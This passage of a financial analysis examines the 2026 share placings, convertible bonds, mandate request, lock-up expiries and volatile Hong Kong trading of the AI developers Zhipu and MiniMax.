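Zhipu also needed the money. By 30 June it had spent over 93% of its IPO proceeds, leaving HK$308 million. It plans to spend 55% of the new money on research and development, including computing power and the repayment of loans it took out to reserve computing capacity. Another 15% is for business expansion and acquisitions, and 30% is for working capital and other general purposes. The placing raised almost nine times Zhipu's adjusted loss for 2025, but the company expects to spend it all by the end of 2027.

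MiniMax started with more cash and was raising money to fund much higher spending. In an August letter to shareholders, it estimated that the July proceeds would add US$92.6 million a month to its research and development spending until the end of 2027. In 2025 it had spent about US$21 million a month. In an interview for *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (Liu, 2026), Shen Meng, a director at Xiangsong Capital, linked the fundraising to competition from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

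Zhipu's high share price also gave it a reason to sell quickly. The placing raised over six times as much as its IPO with less than half as many shares. If scarcity had inflated the price, the placing let Zhipu turn some of that premium into cash at the new investors' expense.

The same sale is evidence that the price did not depend only on a few small trades. Professional investors paid HK$31.4 billion for Zhipu shares immediately after the cornerstones became free to sell. Some may have wanted only a quick profit from the discount, but even they had to believe they could resell the shares for more than HK$1,588.

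### The effect on existing shareholders

An investor who owned 1% of Zhipu before the placing owned 0.96% afterwards, and a 1% holder of MiniMax was left with 0.90%. This dilution does not mean that their shares lost 4% or 10% of their value, because the companies also received cash. If nothing else changes, the share price after a placing should be

(N × P + n × p) / (N + n),

where N is the number of existing shares, P is their price, n is the number of new shares and p is the price paid for them. For Zhipu this gives HK$1,815, only 0.6% below the last close. For MiniMax it gives HK$294, a fall of 1.0%.

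In response, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 9% on the morning of 9 July, to HK$1,989, but MiniMax's fell 9.8% on 10 July and closed at HK$268.60, almost exactly the placing price. On 13 July MiniMax's shares closed at HK$222.60, so investors in the placing had lost 17% on paper before they received their shares.

Dilution explains little of MiniMax's fall. Other investors had little reason to pay HK$297 for a share that institutions had just bought for HK$268. Zhipu's shares were also falling heavily that day. *MiniMax joins China AI fundraising rush with US$2 bil deal* (Fioretti, Sebastian and Stephens) attributes the long decline in MiniMax's shares since March mainly to doubts about its models. In June, MiniMax halved the price of its most advanced model a week after launching it. But Goldman Sachs became more positive about the shares on the day of the placing, citing their valuation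 and the model's low costs.

According to information Liu obtained from MiniMax, more than 20 sovereign and long-term funds increased their stakes through the fundraising, as did several cornerstone and pre-IPO investors. MiniMax had an interest in publicising this. If it is correct, some investors who had just become free to sell were buying more.

### MiniMax's convertible bonds

MiniMax raised another HK$6.5 billion by selling convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. A subsidiary issued the bonds on 16 July, and MiniMax guarantees them. They pay no interest and fall due in 2027.

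Holders can convert the bonds at HK$335 a share, 25% above the placing price and 12.6% above the 9 July close. If they convert all the bonds, MiniMax will issue 19.4 million new shares. Shares from the placing and the bonds would then make up 14.9% of the company and total 3.2 times the number that could trade before July.

Holders who do not convert get their money back with a small premium. The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue 6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds, Bloomberg reports* puts the repayment at 102.75% of the amount lent. (It also mentions interest of 2.75% a year, but MiniMax's own notices describe the bonds as zero-coupon.) At maturity, HK$100 of bonds is therefore worth

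max(102.75, 100 × S / 335),

where S is the share price in Hong Kong dollars. Converting pays only if the shares are above about HK$344. From the 13 July close, they would have to rise 55% to get there. If nobody converts, MiniMax will have to repay about HK$6.7 billion.

By 22 May, companies had raised US$14.2 billion from convertible bonds in Hong Kong in 2026, already the busiest year on record, according to UBS figures in Caixin's *Hong Kong Convertible Bonds Surge as Investors Chase Equity Upside* (2026). Investors were accepting low or even negative yields for the chance to profit from rising shares.

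### Why bond buyers sell the shares short

Many buyers of convertible bonds are hedge funds that do not want to bet on the share price. They also short some of the issuer's shares, so that gains on one position roughly cancel losses on the other.

Suppose a fund buys HK$3.35 million of MiniMax's bonds, which convert into 10,000 shares. The bonds gain or lose about HK$5,000 when the share price moves by HK$1, so the fund shorts 5,000 shares. If the share price drops by HK$10, the fund makes HK$50,000 on the short position and loses about the same on the bonds.

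After a larger fall in the share price, the fund makes a profit. The bonds lose value more slowly as the price drops, because MiniMax still has to repay them, while the short position keeps gaining at the same rate. After a large rise, the bonds gain faster than the short position loses. The fund therefore profits from big swings in either direction, provided that MiniMax can pay its debts and borrowing the shares does not cost too much. Hedgeweek reported that volatility hurt many Asian hedge funds in July 2026, but not a fund using this strategy with Japanese bonds.

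Mondaq's *Concurrent share buyback with convertible bonds offering* describes how banks in Hong Kong combine these short sales and sell the shares off the market in one block. Companies sometimes buy back shares at the same time. The law firm Linklaters (2026) expected a buyback by the aluminium producer China Hongqiao to help bond investors set up their hedges and to soften the effect on the share price. MiniMax instead sold shares alongside its bonds, which added to the supply the market had to absorb.

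If all of MiniMax's bondholders hedged as in the example, they would have shorted 9.7 million shares. That is more than half the shares that could trade before July, but only about 5% of those that could trade after the placing. The bonds would have been much harder to hedge before the lock-up expired.

Shorting the shares would also have been expensive. At May's borrowing rate of 39% a year, shorting 5,000 shares at HK$268 costs HK$523,000 a year, almost 16% of what the fund in the example paid for its bonds. Investors accepted bonds with no interest, which suggests that many expected to borrow shares for less. This evidence is weak, because the right to convert is very valuable when a share is as volatile as MiniMax's, and some buyers may not have hedged at all.

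### MiniMax's request for a new mandate

The placing and the bonds used 87.69% of MiniMax's general mandate, which left room for 7.7 million more shares. On 26 August, the company asked shareholders to replace it with a new mandate for up to 69.8 million shares, or 20% of the enlarged company. It set the vote for 15 September.

MiniMax argued that it would otherwise have little room to issue shares for about nine months, until its next annual meeting in June 2027. It considered bank loans less suitable because they carry interest and can take long to negotiate. A rights issue would have let existing shareholders avoid dilution by giving them the first chance to buy new shares, but MiniMax rejected it as slower and more expensive.

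MiniMax did not urgently need the new mandate. On 21 August, it still had HK$14.9 billion of the HK$15.9 billion it raised, after costs, in July, and it said it had no concrete plans to use the mandate. It may have wanted a way to raise money before the bonds fall due, but it did not give this as a reason.

Renewing a mandate so soon weakens the 20% limit. If MiniMax used the new mandate in full and all the bonds converted, it would have issued 124.8 million shares since June, or 40% of the shares it had then. Public shareholders' stake would fall from 62.4% to 52.0% before any bonds converted.

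Hong Kong's rules leave the decision on the mandate to independent shareholders. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, has about 69% of the votes because of his Class B shares, but he could not vote in favour. Alibaba did not have to abstain on the mandate, but it did have to abstain from a vote at the same meeting on higher limits for its own dealings with MiniMax.

### The Shanghai listing plans

Both companies have also been preparing to sell shares in mainland China. Zhipu's board proposed on 1 June to issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million A shares, equal to 2% to 8% of the company after the issue. At the July placing price, the sale would raise between HK$14 billion and HK$62 billion.

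Zhipu was closer than MiniMax to a mainland listing by early July. Companies that want to list on the mainland first go through "tutoring", in which an investment bank prepares them for the rules. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) confirmed on 7 July that Zhipu had completed this stage and that its shareholders had approved the plan on 22 June. News articles had claimed that Zhipu had withdrawn its tutoring filing. The company called them inaccurate and said it suspected malicious speculation. The articles may have contributed to the 14.6% fall in Zhipu's shares on 6 July. If so, the fall is a less reliable measure of how much investors feared the lock-up expiry.

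MiniMax had signed its tutoring agreement only on 29 May. Asked that week when MiniMax would become profitable, Yan told China Daily that the industry's immediate priority was faster development.

New A shares would trade in Shanghai and not increase the number of shares available in Hong Kong. They could still affect the Hong Kong price, because mainland investors who now buy through Stock Connect could buy the A shares instead. Owners of Zhipu's unlisted shares hoping to sell them in Shanghai would probably have to wait, because mainland rules normally impose a new lock-up on existing holders after such a listing.

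### Trading from mid-July to December

Both shares remained extremely volatile. The table gives some of the largest moves. The figures from 15 July onwards come from headlines and bulletins in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), including *港股大模型概念短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026) and *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026).

| 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 July | about −12% (midday) | −9.8% (close) |
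| 13 July | – | −17% (close) |
| 15 July | +8% | +13% |
| 21 July | nearly +30% | – |
| 21 August | over +11% | over +14% |
| 15 October | over −10% | over −10% |
| 3 December | over +5% | over +15% |
| 4 December | +20% (mid-morning) | +48% (mid-morning) |

The newspaper's figures are mostly intraday moves and omit the quieter days between them, so adding them up would not give the December prices.

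Some of July's swings had causes outside the two companies. According to Hedgeweek, Morgan Stanley told clients on 21 July that Asian hedge funds were being hurt by volatility in popular AI investments, a reversal of earlier market trends and geopolitical uncertainty. One fund had lost about 12% after gaining 63% in the first half of the year. Funds with losses often sell whatever they own, and shares in both AI developers were popular holdings. Hedgeweek reported that the selling had eased in the most recent sessions, which fits the timing of Zhipu's jump on 21 July.

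MiniMax joined Stock Connect on 6 August, which gave investors a separate reason to buy its shares that month. The half-year results are a less likely cause of the jump on 21 August. MiniMax still used its 2025 accounts to discuss its finances in a letter to shareholders on 26 August, which suggests that it had not published the half-year figures by the 21st. Investors may have bought in anticipation of the results, since companies with a December year-end have to publish them by the end of August.

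The bulletin of 4 December gives no reason for MiniMax's 48% rise, but the rise shows that a share price can jump this much without a small free float. About 74% of MiniMax could trade by December, as the lock-ups on all shares except those of its founders and executive directors were due to have ended. Zhipu's shares had also been up 48% at one point on 15 June, according to another headline in 每日经济新闻, but less than 4% of Zhipu could trade then.

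MiniMax also rose more than Zhipu on each of the four days in the table when both went up, although a far larger fraction of its shares could be traded. Hong and colleagues' model predicts that Zhipu would rise more if the companies were otherwise alike. But Zhipu was worth about eight times as much as MiniMax at the July placing prices, and investors had more doubts about MiniMax's AI models, so good news may have changed their opinion of MiniMax more. Newspapers also report unusual days, so a comparison of all trading days might give a different result.

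### Did short selling become easier, and did valuations fall?

Sceptics had more ways to bet against both companies after July. More owners could lend their shares to short sellers, especially at MiniMax, where the number of tradable shares had grown about twelvefold by mid-July. From August, sceptics could also use options.

These changes should have made short selling cheaper. Comparing later borrowing costs with May's 39% at MiniMax and 27% at Zhipu would test this directly. If a shortage of tradable shares caused the high fees, MiniMax's should have fallen more than Zhipu's, because its supply of tradable shares grew much more. A high fee at MiniMax in the autumn would point to strong demand from short sellers instead.

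The convertible bonds make the number of shares sold short harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *A hot arbitrage trade* (2025) reported that short positions in the jeweller Chow Tai Fook rose from about 14% to 39% of the available shares after it issued convertible bonds in June 2025. A similar rise at MiniMax after 16 July would not prove that more investors thought its shares were overpriced.

The table compares valuations at the prices institutions paid in July. It divides each company's market value by its annual revenue, estimated by doubling revenue for the first half of 2026. Revenue is the same for both dates, so changes in the ratio come from the share price and the new shares.

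| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tradable part of the company, mid-May | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Market value as a multiple of revenue, mid-May | about 230 | about 140 |
| Tradable part of the company, after the placing | 13.5% | about 58% |
| Market value as a multiple of revenue, at the placing price | about 340 | about 50 |

MiniMax's valuation fell by almost two-thirds, while Zhipu's rose by nearly half even though its tradable shares had grown 3.6-fold. The scarcity argument doesn't explain that rise. It does better at explaining the gap between the companies, because Zhipu had far fewer tradable shares and a much higher valuation. But Zhipu's valuation was already higher in May, when the two free floats were similar, and since then its GLM-5.2 model had been a success while MiniMax's M3 had disappointed.

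### What is still locked

The largest remaining release is at Zhipu. From 8 January 2027, its older shareholders will be able to sell about 178 million H shares. HSBC counted these shares as 40% of the company, and the July placing reduced that to 38%. Zhipu's tradable shares would grow from about 63 million to 241 million, or 3.8-fold, a bigger increase than in July. At the placing price, the newly released shares would be worth HK$283 billion, nine times the value of the shares Zhipu sold in the placing.

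Zhipu could also issue more shares. It had promised its placing agent not to do so until 11 September, 60 days after the sale closed. Its general mandate still allows it to issue 69.4 million shares, more than all the Zhipu shares that could trade after the placing.

At MiniMax, the founders and executive directors hold 91.5 million shares, now 26% of the company, that also stay locked until January 2027. The founders' voluntary 12-month lock-up may run until July 2027 if it is counted from the July reports, or until January 2028 if it adds a year to the existing lock-up.

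Yan would give up some of his control over MiniMax by selling, because Class B shares lose their extra votes on conversion.
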